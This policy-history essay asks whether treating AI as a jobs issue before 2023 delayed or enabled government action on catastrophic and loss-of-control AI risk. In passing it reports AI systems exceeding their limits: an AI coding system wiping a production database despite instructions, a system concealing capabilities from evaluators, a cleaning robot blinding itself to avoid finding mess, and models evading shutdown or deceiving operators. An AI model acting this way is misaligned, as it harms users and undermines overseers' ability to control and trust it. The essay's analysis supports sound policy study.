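# Did treating AI as a jobs issue before 2023 delay or enable policy on catastrophic AI risk?

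## How governments came to see AI as a jobs issue, and what changed in 2023

Between 2013 and 2022, governments discussing how artificial intelligence might affect society focused mostly on work, including how many jobs machines would take over, which skills would keep their value, and who would need retraining. In 2023, within months of one another, several governments began making policy on a different danger, that AI might cause mass death or permanently escape human control. One view is that the long focus on jobs delayed this policy, another is that it made the policy easier to develop, and a third is that it made little difference. Few authors have argued the question in exactly these terms, so most of the evidence is in institutional records of which offices governments had, who staffed them, and what happened to them when priorities changed.

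### The employment frame

The employment frame is the habit of treating AI's large-scale effects as a matter of jobs, skills and wages. Its best-known figure dates from September 2013, when the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that about 47 per cent of US employment was at risk of computerisation. They used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from examples, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be computerised. The 47 per cent figure measures exposure. It does not measure how many workers in those occupations employers would actually replace, how soon, or what new work would appear in the meantime.

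An official who reads such an estimate will want to know how many jobs are exposed at home, which skills will still be in demand, and what training to pay for. The White House took up similar questions in its 2016 reports on AI, and British officials were still raising them in 2023. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a paper by its science office and not a statement of policy, describes five possible versions of 2030. In one, "AI disrupts the workforce", automation spreads fastest in sectors such as IT, accounting and transport, and unemployment and poverty rise. The policy questions at the end are how to give workers the right skills, whether to change the tax system when firms gain greatly from automation, and whether higher productivity could give people a better work-life balance.

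*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments set in motion at a 2023 summit, covers the usual remedies for AI's effects on jobs. It lists slowing deployment to give workers time to adapt and favoring AI that creates new tasks for people alongside the ones it automates. It also discusses retraining, on which studies show mixed results. The size of the problem was still unclear when the report was written. National studies from Denmark and the United States had found no link between AI and overall employment, while other research had found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

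Before 2023, governments' AI policies covered ethics, privacy and research funding as well as jobs. Any claim about the effects of treating AI as a jobs issue has to allow for that other work.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse a system or because of how the system itself behaves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) includes both causes, describing a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

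Loss of control is the part of catastrophic risk in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Official definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, illustrate the difference with a real case in which an AI coding system wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The incident fits the European definition but not the stricter one, because people regained control easily.

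Stix and colleagues therefore propose three grades of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapt from a US national risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The wiped database is a deviation, and a government that responds only to incidents of that size is not yet making policy on catastrophic risk.

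General AI, or AGI, means AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. British officials focused their 2023 analysis on the capabilities of frontier AI rather than AGI, reasoning that a model could be dangerous without matching people at everything. They reported that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely, but concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to rule one out. Bengio and colleagues described much the same split in 2026.

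Job loss and loss of control have different causes. Job loss happens when an employer adopts an AI system because it does a task well and cheaply, and the same application often both raises productivity and harms the worker. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that is able to undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the access to cause harm. The UK government's scenarios present the two problems separately. In the workforce scenario, unemployment climbs while many users regard the systems as technically safe. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", some employers use the gains from AI to shorten the working week, and the worry is that evaluators cannot tell whether a system sold as AGI is concealing what it can do.

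The expertise needed also differs. To learn about jobs, a government needs labour economists and good data on hiring, wages and AI adoption, but to learn whether a model can deceive its operators or copy itself to another machine, it needs people who can test the model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argues that outsiders could not verify the tests that AI companies ran on their own models, and that only governments could run tests that draw on very sensitive national security knowledge. The institute's early priorities were misuse, societal impacts such as bias and manipulation, the security of AI systems, and loss of control, and did not include employment.

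Retraining workers would not stop a model from evading shutdown, so loss of control needs different remedies. The British scenario paper suggests limits on the tools a model can reach, tripwires that detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off, and a duty to report the training of very large models. Evidence about jobs tends to arrive gradually, and a government that reacts late can still help the people affected. After a loss of control it may be too late to react, so a delay of a few years could do far more harm there than in jobs policy.

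Labour market disruption and catastrophic AI risk share a driver, AI's ability to act autonomously. Bengio and colleagues write that systems able to carry out long tasks without supervision would speed up this disruption, and they list autonomy among the abilities that could enable loss of control. So an office that followed automation closely might have had early warning of catastrophic risk, provided somebody in it was studying the AI systems as well as the occupations.

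### The dates, 2013 to 2023

- **September 2013.** Frey and Osborne publish their estimate for the United States.
- **Late 2016.** The White House publishes its reports on AI.
- **1 January 2021.** The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now part of the U.S. Code, becomes law.
- **November 2021.** All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
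- **24 April 2023.** With the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Britain funds a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose stated aims are at first largely economic.
- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signs the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe development and use of AI.
- **1 November 2023.** At the Bletchley Park summit the UK government (2023) announces that 28 countries and the European Union have agreed the Bletchley Declaration.
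- **1 November 2023.** The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) sets out plans for an American body to evaluate the most advanced models.
- **2 November 2023.** Britain opens its own AI Safety Institute, which, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, puts the taskforce on a permanent footing.
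- **December 2023.** EU negotiators agree on the AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models, and the code of practice that later fills in those rules treats loss of control as a systemic risk.

The American order is the clearest sign that jobs and catastrophic risk had become separate subjects. Its first principle is that AI must be safe and secure, and a separate principle covers support for workers, including job training and a voice for unions. The order also defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Developers of certain such models had to red-team them (test them for flaws in a structured way) and report to the federal government, according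 to the law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023).

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal attention since then from AI safety to AI security, especially cybersecurity. The dispute over treating AI as a jobs issue is about how policy on catastrophic risk began, but how much an early start was worth also depends on whether that policy lasted.

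### What "delayed" and "enabled" claim

To say that the employment frame delayed policy on catastrophic risk is to compare 2023, when governments started making such policy, with the year they would have started if they had framed AI differently from 2013 onwards. If they would have started in 2019, the frame delayed policy by four years. If they would have started only in 2026, it brought policy forward by three. If they would have started in 2023 regardless, because the technology forced them to act, the frame made no difference to the date. The claim that the frame enabled policy can also be about quality, since without it governments might have acted in the same year but with fewer competent staff and worse plans.

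Whether the employment frame delayed or enabled policy on catastrophic risk depends largely on the alternative it is compared with. If ministers had spent those ten years treating AI as a safety problem, they would probably have addressed catastrophic risk sooner. If they had ignored AI, they might have addressed it later. Attention to jobs could have been worse than attention to safety but better than no attention, so people who hold the "delayed" and "enabled" views may simply have different alternatives in mind. The answer can also vary by place and year. A ministry could have declined to consider a warning in 2016 because AI was the labour department's business, then drawn on that department's analysts in 2023, while a neighbouring ministry did neither.

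The case that treating AI as a jobs issue delayed policy on catastrophic risk rests largely on crowding out, in which attention to one problem reduces attention to another. The case that it enabled such policy rests on state capacity, meaning the people, legal powers, money and technical means a government has for a task, and on ownership, meaning that a named office is responsible for a problem and must report on it or act. In 2023 a minister told the UK Parliament that the science and technology department had set up a central AI risk function to "identify, measure and monitor" AI risks, which comes close to ownership. Those who think the jobs framing mattered little can point to a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide and new policy can pass. On that account, ChatGPT and the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk opened the window,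 and a decade of reports on automation had little to do with it.

### Four tests of inheritance

State capacity leaves traces. If offices built to deal with jobs enabled later policy on catastrophic risk, the bodies that governments created in 2023 should have taken something over from them, and there are four places to look:

- **People.** Did staff move from the older office to the newer one?
- **Legal powers.** Does the newer body act under authority that a government first gave to the older one?
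- **Money.** Did it take over an existing budget?
- **Written plans.** Did its founders work from proposals that the older office had drafted?

In a hypothetical country, the government opened an Office for Automation and Skills in 2017. The office had twelve analysts, a budget of 4 million a year, the power to demand staffing data from large employers, and a published plan for retraining. In 2023 the government set up a Model Testing Centre and moved three of the analysts there because they knew how to build a measurement programme from scratch. The treasury funded the centre with a new grant, and outside researchers wrote its plan. The labour ministry kept the power to demand data, which would not have helped the centre because it covered employers, not AI developers. The centre therefore got staff from the jobs office, but not its money, legal powers or plan.

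Those three analysts are some evidence that treating AI as a jobs issue enabled policy on catastrophic risk. The evidence is weaker if the centre could have hired equally good people from a university or a statistics office within the same few months. In real cases, a new body can also inherit only part of its predecessor's work. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that Britain's new institute would continue the taskforce's safety research while the work on public-sector uses of AI stayed in the department.

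The U.S. AI Safety Institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the U.S. Department of Commerce presented it as building on NIST's long history of developing standards. The new institute did inherit capacity from an older body, but this is evidence that treating AI as a jobs issue helped later policy only if worries about automation had helped create that capacity.

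Failing all four tests would weaken the case that treating AI as a jobs issue enabled policy on catastrophic risk, but it would not prove delay, because the results would be the same if the framing had made no difference. Showing delay would require different evidence, such as a proposal on catastrophic risk that officials received before 2023 and set aside because they were busy with AI's effects on jobs.

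## The argument that the employment frame delayed policy

The employment frame could have delayed policy on catastrophic AI risk in five ways. Officials may have spent their limited attention for AI on jobs. Governments may have given the subject to their economy, labour and skills departments. Those departments may have hired economists instead of the machine-learning and security specialists they needed. The remedies for job loss, such as retraining and income support, never required anyone to examine a model. When forecasts of mass job loss did not come true, officials may have learned to discount any large claim about AI.

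No named author appears to have argued in print that the employment frame delayed policy, so the case has to be built from related work. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) come closest in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They read speeches, press releases and national AI strategies from African governments, and found close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to AI safety. However, they describe a focus on economic catch-up, which includes more than jobs. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger complained in 2021 that AI policy largely ignored general AI, and, according to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), he called that policy myopic and dominated by industry. He did not blame a preoccupation with work.

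Critics more often complain that catastrophic risk crowds out concern about jobs than the reverse. *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism* (Kuszynski, 2023), published the day after the Bletchley summit ended, argued that the focus on frontier AI drew attention away from unemployment and inequality, and that governments should leave existential risk to philosophers. A later paper, *Position* (2025), argues that the AI safety field should give priority to the future of work. Both complaints and the delay argument depend on the assumption that attention to one AI issue reduces attention to another. Researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments.

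### Attention, and Obama's 2016 interview

A minister can follow only a few AI problems at once, and a parliamentary inquiry that spends six of its eight sessions on automation has two left for everything else. Attention to jobs may therefore have crowded out catastrophic risk. If it did, speeches and consultations from before 2023 should be mostly about work. That pattern would prove little without evidence that an official set aside the risk of losing control of AI because jobs were more pressing.

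Barack Obama came closer to this than any other head of government of the period. *Wired* published his conversation with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. Obama distinguished specialised AI, which performs particular tasks, from the general AI of science fiction. Citing his top science advisers, he said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", Crosbie reported in *Obama Reassures USA*. He still thought general AI was worth thinking about, partly because it raised questions of choice and free will that also mattered for specialised systems.

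Obama then said, "Most people aren't spending a lot of time right now worrying about singularity," as quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016). (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave human intelligence far behind.) He said people worried instead about whether a machine would replace them at work. Obama tended towards optimism, because workers had found new jobs after earlier waves of technology, but he thought this time might be somewhat different because AI applied so widely. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* includes extracts in which he predicts that highly skilled people will do well while low-skilled workers become redundant or see their wages held down, and calls for a "societal conversation" about managing the change.

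On security, Obama said he had told his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world, but to worry about hostile states or groups breaking into systems, a problem he considered much like existing cybersecurity work. His example, quoted by Uproxx, was a self-teaching algorithm that someone had instructed to obtain the nuclear codes and launch missiles. *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016), quotes a different passage, in which Obama compares digital threats to pandemics, where walls are no use and governments need systems that detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines quickly. He thought the same model might help with threats from AI.

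His remarks on general AI are the most useful to the delay argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, reproduced them in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Obama saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If people could see it coming over three decades, or five, then "future generations, or our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to figure it out. For the present he wanted government to regulate with a light touch and invest heavily in research. He noted that a programme on the scale of the space race would cost $80 billion a year, and guessed that federal spending on AI was under $1 billion. (The White House's own reports that month put it at just over $1 billion for 2015, according to Robohub.)

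The president discussed jobs as a problem for his own time and general AI as one for his grandchildren's, but the reasons he gave don't show that concern about jobs crowded out concern about general AI. His line about the singularity described what the public worried about. The threat he told officials to put ahead of a machine takeover was cyberattacks, not job losses. He was willing to wait because his advisers thought general AI was far off, which would have been a reason to wait even if nobody had been worried about work. The suggestion about benchmarks also weakens the delay argument, since a government that had followed it up could have begun measuring general capabilities in 2017.

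Official attention to AI was also growing rather than staying fixed. Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The report also called the US Congress of 2019 to 2021 the most AI-focused in history. Worry about jobs may have helped produce some of that growth, but very little of the new attention went to loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted only a handful of members of Congress who had publicly discussed general AI or loss of control by early 2023, compared with 40 more recently.

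Disbelief would explain officials' neglect of catastrophic AI risk just as well as crowding out does, because an official who thinks a danger is absurd will neglect it even if nobody is discussing jobs. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed civil servants and others who worked on emerging technologies in Britain, the United States, the United Nations and the European Commission, and identified scepticism as one of the four main themes in their answers. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that people no longer systematically ridicule extreme AI risks, which implies that they once did. He adds that people still don't take the risks seriously enough.

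### Which departments had the subject

Once an economy department has written a country's AI strategy, letters and parliamentary questions about AI tend to go there. Its staff are responsible for growth and employment, so nobody has the job of handling a warning about losing control of AI. If this account is right, government files should show that economic offices wrote the main AI documents and that warnings reached those offices and stopped there.

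The White House's December 2016 report on AI and the economy is consistent with the first half of this argument, that policymakers treated AI as a jobs issue. The Executive Office of the President credits the report to a team that included staff from the Council of Economic Advisers and the Domestic Policy Council.

But that report was a follow-up to one published in October 2016. Before the October report, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is not an economic office, held a workshop on safety and control in June and asked the public for information about AI. MIRI reprints some of the replies. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four research topics, including how to stop a system from resisting human interruption and how to oversee one when feedback is sparse. Andrew Critch of MIRI warned that a powerful system might find "creative"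 ways around its constraints. The office was able to consider these warnings, but the October report still advised that long-term worries about general AI should have little effect on current policy.

Other replies in the same batch help explain why. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. This advice came from computer scientists, the people whom proponents of the delay argument think governments should have been consulting, rather than from labour officials.

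The next change in US policy also had little to do with jobs. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the Trump administration dropped Obama's effort to build a federal AI framework and concentrated on military AI and cybersecurity. A gap in responsibility for AI risk can also persist after the employment frame has lost its influence. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to a book warning of extinction from AI, said that nearly everyone in power still imagined "somebody else" would solve the problem, two years after governments founded their AI safety institutes. This is a campaigner's impression, but it describes the same gap with no labour department involved.

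### The missing specialists

An AI unit in a labour department has good reason to hire economists, but they can't test AI models. If the employment frame shaped hiring, payrolls from before 2023 should show that government AI teams were mostly economists, and the AI bodies founded that year should have had to recruit most of their technical staff from outside government.

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021) proposed that governments systematically measure what AI systems could do and how they affected society. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that governments did not have detailed or timely information about AI, or the tools to step in early. Governments managed the economy with figures such as inflation but had no comparable measures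 for AI, and they relied on calling experts together, which was "too ad-hoc and slow". Whittlestone and Clark also wrote that governments needed more staff who could analyse advanced technology.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test AI products already on the market, follow research through benchmarks and publications, and watch who was using large amounts of computing power. Language models trained with more computing power had greater potential for both benefit and harm, so tracking heavy use would give governments early warning of which companies were likely to have highly capable systems soon. Whittlestone and Clark also suggested that governments should develop new kinds of oversight in response to progress towards more autonomous systems.

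Fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, they predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release harmful products that officials had no means to address. The information gap would widen until some release surprised policymakers and led to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Private interests would fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial needs.

All this shows that governments lacked expertise, but not that the employment frame was the reason. Whittlestone and Clark instead blame the speed of the technology, which traditional ways of governing could not match. Their examples of governments caught unprepared are facial recognition, faked videos, biased systems and online recommendations that radicalise people. Governments lacked expertise on these too, although nobody had treated them as jobs issues, so the shortage probably had a more general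 cause than labour departments' hiring habits.

Several factors may have kept technical people out of government. AI companies could pay far more than ministries. Researchers' tastes may also have mattered. The AI and biotechnology researchers interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) placed a high value on pursuing interesting research for its own sake, and ministries offer little opportunity for that. An interest in jobs did not always keep technical people out, however. Obama's deputy chief technology officers included Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and Obama told *Wired* that the talent gap between the federal government and the private sector was "not wide at all", although he called the technology gap "massive".

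Showing that the employment frame caused the shortage of technical staff would require comparing governments that relied heavily on the frame with governments that didn't, and finding fewer such staff in the first group after accounting for budgets and pay. No such comparison seems to exist. The British taskforce described how little expertise it found in 2023 but did not explain the shortage, so its account doesn't show that the employment frame was the cause either.

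Better monitoring would also have solved only part of the problem. Whittlestone and Clark imagined officials testing AI systems that any customer could buy, without privileged access. That might have given governments practice and trained staff, but it would not have let them examine a dangerous model before its release.

### Remedies that never touched a model

A department that pays for retraining can do its job without examining AI systems, because a displaced accountant needs the same help whatever software displaced her. Governments could therefore have spent years on jobs policy without anyone in them learning how to test a model. If that happened, their programmes should have funded training and benefits but not technical evaluation.

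The evidence fits this argument well. TOP500's *White House Frames AI Policy* lists the help for workers proposed in the December 2016 report: stronger unemployment insurance and healthcare support, more bargaining power, wage protection, and fewer geographical barriers to finding work. None of these measures required officials to examine an AI model.

Concern about bias, by contrast, led NIST to test more than a hundred facial recognition systems from many companies in 2019. As Whittlestone and Clark describe, it found large differences in how well the systems worked for different groups of people and published about 1,200 further pages of technical analysis. NIST could not have measured those differences without running the systems. This is the best evidence that the AI problems a government chooses to work on affect the skills it acquires, and it suggests that ten years spent mostly on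 bias would have produced more people able to test a model than ten years spent mostly on jobs.

Still, retraining programmes delayed the building of a testing laboratory only if their money or staff would otherwise have gone to one, and there is little sign that anyone was proposing one to labour ministries in 2017. Jobs policy could also have required technical work. One pilot project that Whittlestone and Clark suggest would track the use of AI for economically important tasks so that governments could forecast changes in people's jobs. They also wanted better tests of robots, partly because progress in robotics would affect how many jobs machines could take over. A labour department that had taken up this work would have been measuring AI capabilities for its own purposes.

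### Forecasts that did not come true

Officials who had read for years that machines would soon take half of all jobs, and then saw employment hold up, might well have been unimpressed by the next alarming claim about AI. If so, there should be a speech or memo in which someone dismisses catastrophic risk because the predicted job losses didn't happen.

Examples are hard to find. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, comes close. It calls the fear of mass unemployment wrong, and in the same passage it describes the humanlike quality of generative AI as an illusion and repeats a remark by Meta's chief AI scientist that AI is not as smart as a cat. The commentary thus doubts both the job losses and AI's abilities, but its case against mass unemployment goes back to the workers who attacked machines in the early nineteenth century and does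 not depend on the failure of any recent forecast.

Of the five mechanisms, this one has the least support. The most famous forecast, Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, measured only how exposed jobs were to automation, so full employment in 2018 could not refute it. Officials also had older reasons to doubt claims about AI. Koenig's 2016 letter to the White House described "waves of exaggerated optimism and pessimism" about what AI could do, and the disappointments that followed them. In 2023, governments convened a summit on catastrophic risk within a year of ChatGPT's release, which they would hardly have done if they had learned to dismiss large claims about AI.

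### A warning in 2018

Suppose that in March 2018 a university research group writes to its country's prime minister. The group warns that developers may, within fifteen years, train AI systems that work around attempts to correct or stop them. It asks the government to make a named official responsible for the problem and to start tracking who trains the largest models.

The prime minister's office forwards the letter to the economy department, which wrote the national AI strategy. The department's AI unit has nine people, six of them economists. The official who opens the letter has a budget for retraining grants and the power to ask large employers about their staffing, but she cannot make a developer disclose anything, and none of her colleagues can judge the technical claim. She asks the national computing society for advice, and it replies that such systems are decades away, much as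 its American counterparts told the White House in 2016. She then thanks the research group and files the letter.

She could have sent the letter on to the science ministry and recommended funding for research, since Bostrom had already published a list of topics he considered ready to start. For a junior analyst's salary, she could also have had someone read AI papers and estimate the computing power behind each result, as Whittlestone and Clark later proposed. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published such estimates that May. She would have learned very little from testing a model for loss of control, because no system in 2018 could escape control in the sense the letter meant.

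If the country had never treated AI as a jobs issue, the letter might have gone to the science ministry or a security ministry instead. Officials in the science ministry know more computer scientists, but most of those scientists would also have said "decades". In a security ministry, the letter would have competed with cyberattacks for attention, and Obama's instructions to his own team suggest that cyberattacks would have taken priority. Either ministry could also have used two common arguments for postponing AI policy that *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports: the technology was still at an early stage, and clumsy rules might deprive society of its benefits. In 2018, the employment frame probably kept this country from gaining a small research grant and perhaps a named official.

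The larger delay, if there was one, would have begun in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a much more capable language model than its predecessors. A science official who still had responsibility for the letter might have asked the computing society whether its answer was still "decades". The economists in the AI unit would more likely have asked which writing jobs were now exposed. In this scenario, the employment frame delayed policy by up to three years, from 2020 to 2023. To show that such a delay happened in a real country, a historian would need the original warning, the note that sent it to the economy department, and some evidence that officials there did not revisit the warning after GPT-3 appeared.

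## The argument that the employment frame enabled policy

The case that the employment frame enabled policy on catastrophic risk rests on a comparison with what governments would have done if nobody had worried about automation. Concern about jobs gave them a respectable reason to set up AI offices when few ministers would have paid for one to study loss of control, and they could build on those offices when opinion changed in 2023. In the 2018 example, the prime minister's office at least had an AI unit to send the warning to. Without concern about automation, that country might have had no AI strategy and no official responsible for letters about AI.

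No author seems to have argued that treating AI as a jobs issue, in particular, enabled policy on catastrophic risk. The White House argued in 2016 that work on AI's present risks would prepare the government for later ones, and several scholars have taken similar positions, but they mostly had bias, weapons, privacy and accidents in mind. The argument about jobs is a reconstruction with four mechanisms: existing AI offices could take on new duties, advisory bodies gave outside experts access to government, legislatures could extend laws and budgets already in place, and officials had grown used to treating AI as important.

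### Offices, advisers, laws and habits

A minister can give an existing office a new duty by letter, while a new office needs money and staff before it can do anything. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* recommended an agency to coordinate AI policy, because new agencies had helped with earlier technologies by gathering expertise and clarifying who was responsible for what. A government that created such an agency to deal with automation would still have had it when attention turned to catastrophic risk. Britain's Office for AI is the kind of body that could have taken on the new work. If such offices helped in this way, the first staff of the 2023 safety bodies should have come from them within weeks of the decision to set those bodies up.

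The White House's 2016 consultation shows how outside experts can get policymakers to listen. The National Science and Technology Council drew on it for *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which quotes at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how to stop AI systems causing unintended harm. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that switches off its vision so it won't find any mess. The paper's first author, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, spoke at one of the consultation's workshops.

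Sceptics had the same access to the consultation. Among the replies that MIRI reprints, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding of the technology, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Because a science office ran the consultation, it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the employment frame helped. Evidence for the frame would be a case in which a government appointed an expert to advise on automation and the expert later used the position to raise loss of control.

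Extending a law is usually quicker than writing a new one. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) argues that existing regulation can supply the "second-best tools" for a new AI problem, and that using them is often better than waiting. Where policymakers built on earlier AI policy in this way, a measure from 2023 should cite an older AI statute or draw on an older AI budget. Laws about work seem hard to extend like this. The paper mentions one that regulates the use of AI in job interviews, but it covers employers, not AI developers.

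The last mechanism has the least evidence behind it. Officials who had read for years that AI would transform the economy may have needed less persuading that it could also be dangerous. If so, one would expect some of them to have cited AI's expected effects on work as a reason for taking catastrophic risk seriously. The record from 2023 points instead to the influence of AI executives. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, referred to the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies. A government that already thought AI was central to growth had more reason to invite those executives in, but this connects the employment frame to risk policy only weakly.

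### The White House's case for starting with present risks

The clearest statement of the capacity-building idea is a paragraph by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The Council accepted what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the right policies for the near-to-medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The Council argued that the best way to build capacity for the speculative risks was to tackle milder ones that already existed, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

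The Council listed security, privacy and safety as existing risks, but not jobs. It left the economics of automation to a separate White House working group. The list begins with "such as", so the Council may not have meant to exclude jobs. But its discussion of safety explains why some subjects give officials better practice than others.

Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told a workshop that because AI algorithms were opaque, the best protection was to list many possible bad outcomes and write specialised tests for them. The Council also thought AI developers could learn from the makers of aircraft and power plants how to build a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. An official who had learned to judge safety cases for self-driving cars would have had a head start on frontier models in 2023 over one who had spent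 the same years forecasting unemployment by occupation.

MIRI called the report "very promising", described its recommendations on general AI as reasonable, and was glad that the White House had discussed the subject in substance at all. This response is less surprising given that Nate Soares, in one of MIRI's submissions, had recommended against broad regulation and wanted the effort to go into technical research on safety and control. Many people who feared general AI in 2016 were therefore asking the government for much the same things as people who didn't.

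Some wanted the government to do more. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, expected AI to put many people out of work soon and eventually to do every job better than humans. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and the government to detect and analyse powerful systems much as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An official who thought the fears baseless would hardly have funded that work, so even in 2016 the two sets of policies were not quite the same.

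HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion piece from that October, complained, fairly, that the White House seemed to be "betting" that the warnings were not worth worrying about yet. The Council's argument works only if the danger is distant and everything needed to meet it can be built quickly. In a footnote, the Council itself reported that expert estimates for general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and it cited a survey in which half the researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. If general AI might arrive in 2030, a government that needs ten years to build a monitoring system has to start by 2020, and by then the policies for the two cases differ.

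The Council partly covered this risk by recommending that its AI subcommittee watch for milestones and report on them regularly to senior officials. Researchers had told the Council that signs of approaching general AI might include a single system handling a wider range of loosely structured tasks, a single method doing work that had previously needed several, and progress on technical problems such as transfer learning. In transfer learning, a model applies what it has learned to new tasks. The Council's example was a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then learn to translate Chinese into French, or write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

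By the end of 2022 ChatGPT could translate between all those languages and write the poetry, so a warning sign the Council had described appeared within about six years. If an official was still tracking the milestones then and raised the alarm, that would be good evidence for the capacity-building idea. But the credit would go to a science council and its subcommittee, whose remit was much wider than jobs.

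By 2023, the Council's claim that the policies were the same whether or not the fears were justified no longer held. *Taking control* (2023) proposed that governments ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computing power and create a multinational body to enforce the ban. Companies working below that cap but above a lower threshold would have to produce affirmative evidence that their systems were safe. Nobody who thinks the fears unjustified would accept such a ban. In 2016, when the danger seemed remote, the claim roughly described what most people were asking for, but it became less accurate as the danger seemed to get closer.

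### Working together without agreeing why

Six days before the Council's report came out, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* ran an essay by Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, on the dispute between experts worried about superintelligence and those worried about existing AI. Baum (2016) thought both groups would gain if AI researchers cared more about benefiting society, if more of them worked on safety, and if governments made better policy. As an example of shared safety problems, Baum compared a military drone that must not kill civilians with a share-trading superintelligence that must not attack people. In both cases, the designers have given a machine one goal and need it to avoid doing harm while pursuing that goal.

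In the essay, Baum thought governments had "little capacity to make smart policy" on AI, partly because computer scientists had less of a tradition of working with policymakers than biotechnologists or nuclear engineers did. Seven years later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) still found it unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI reliably, and partly for that reason proposed that developers carry the burden of proof. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) still treats state capacity as the bottleneck.

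These are judgements rather than measurements, and evaluating a frontier model in 2023 was much harder than anything governments needed to do with AI in 2016. Still, if years of work on near-term AI had built the capacity that catastrophic risk required, one would expect fewer complaints that it was missing.

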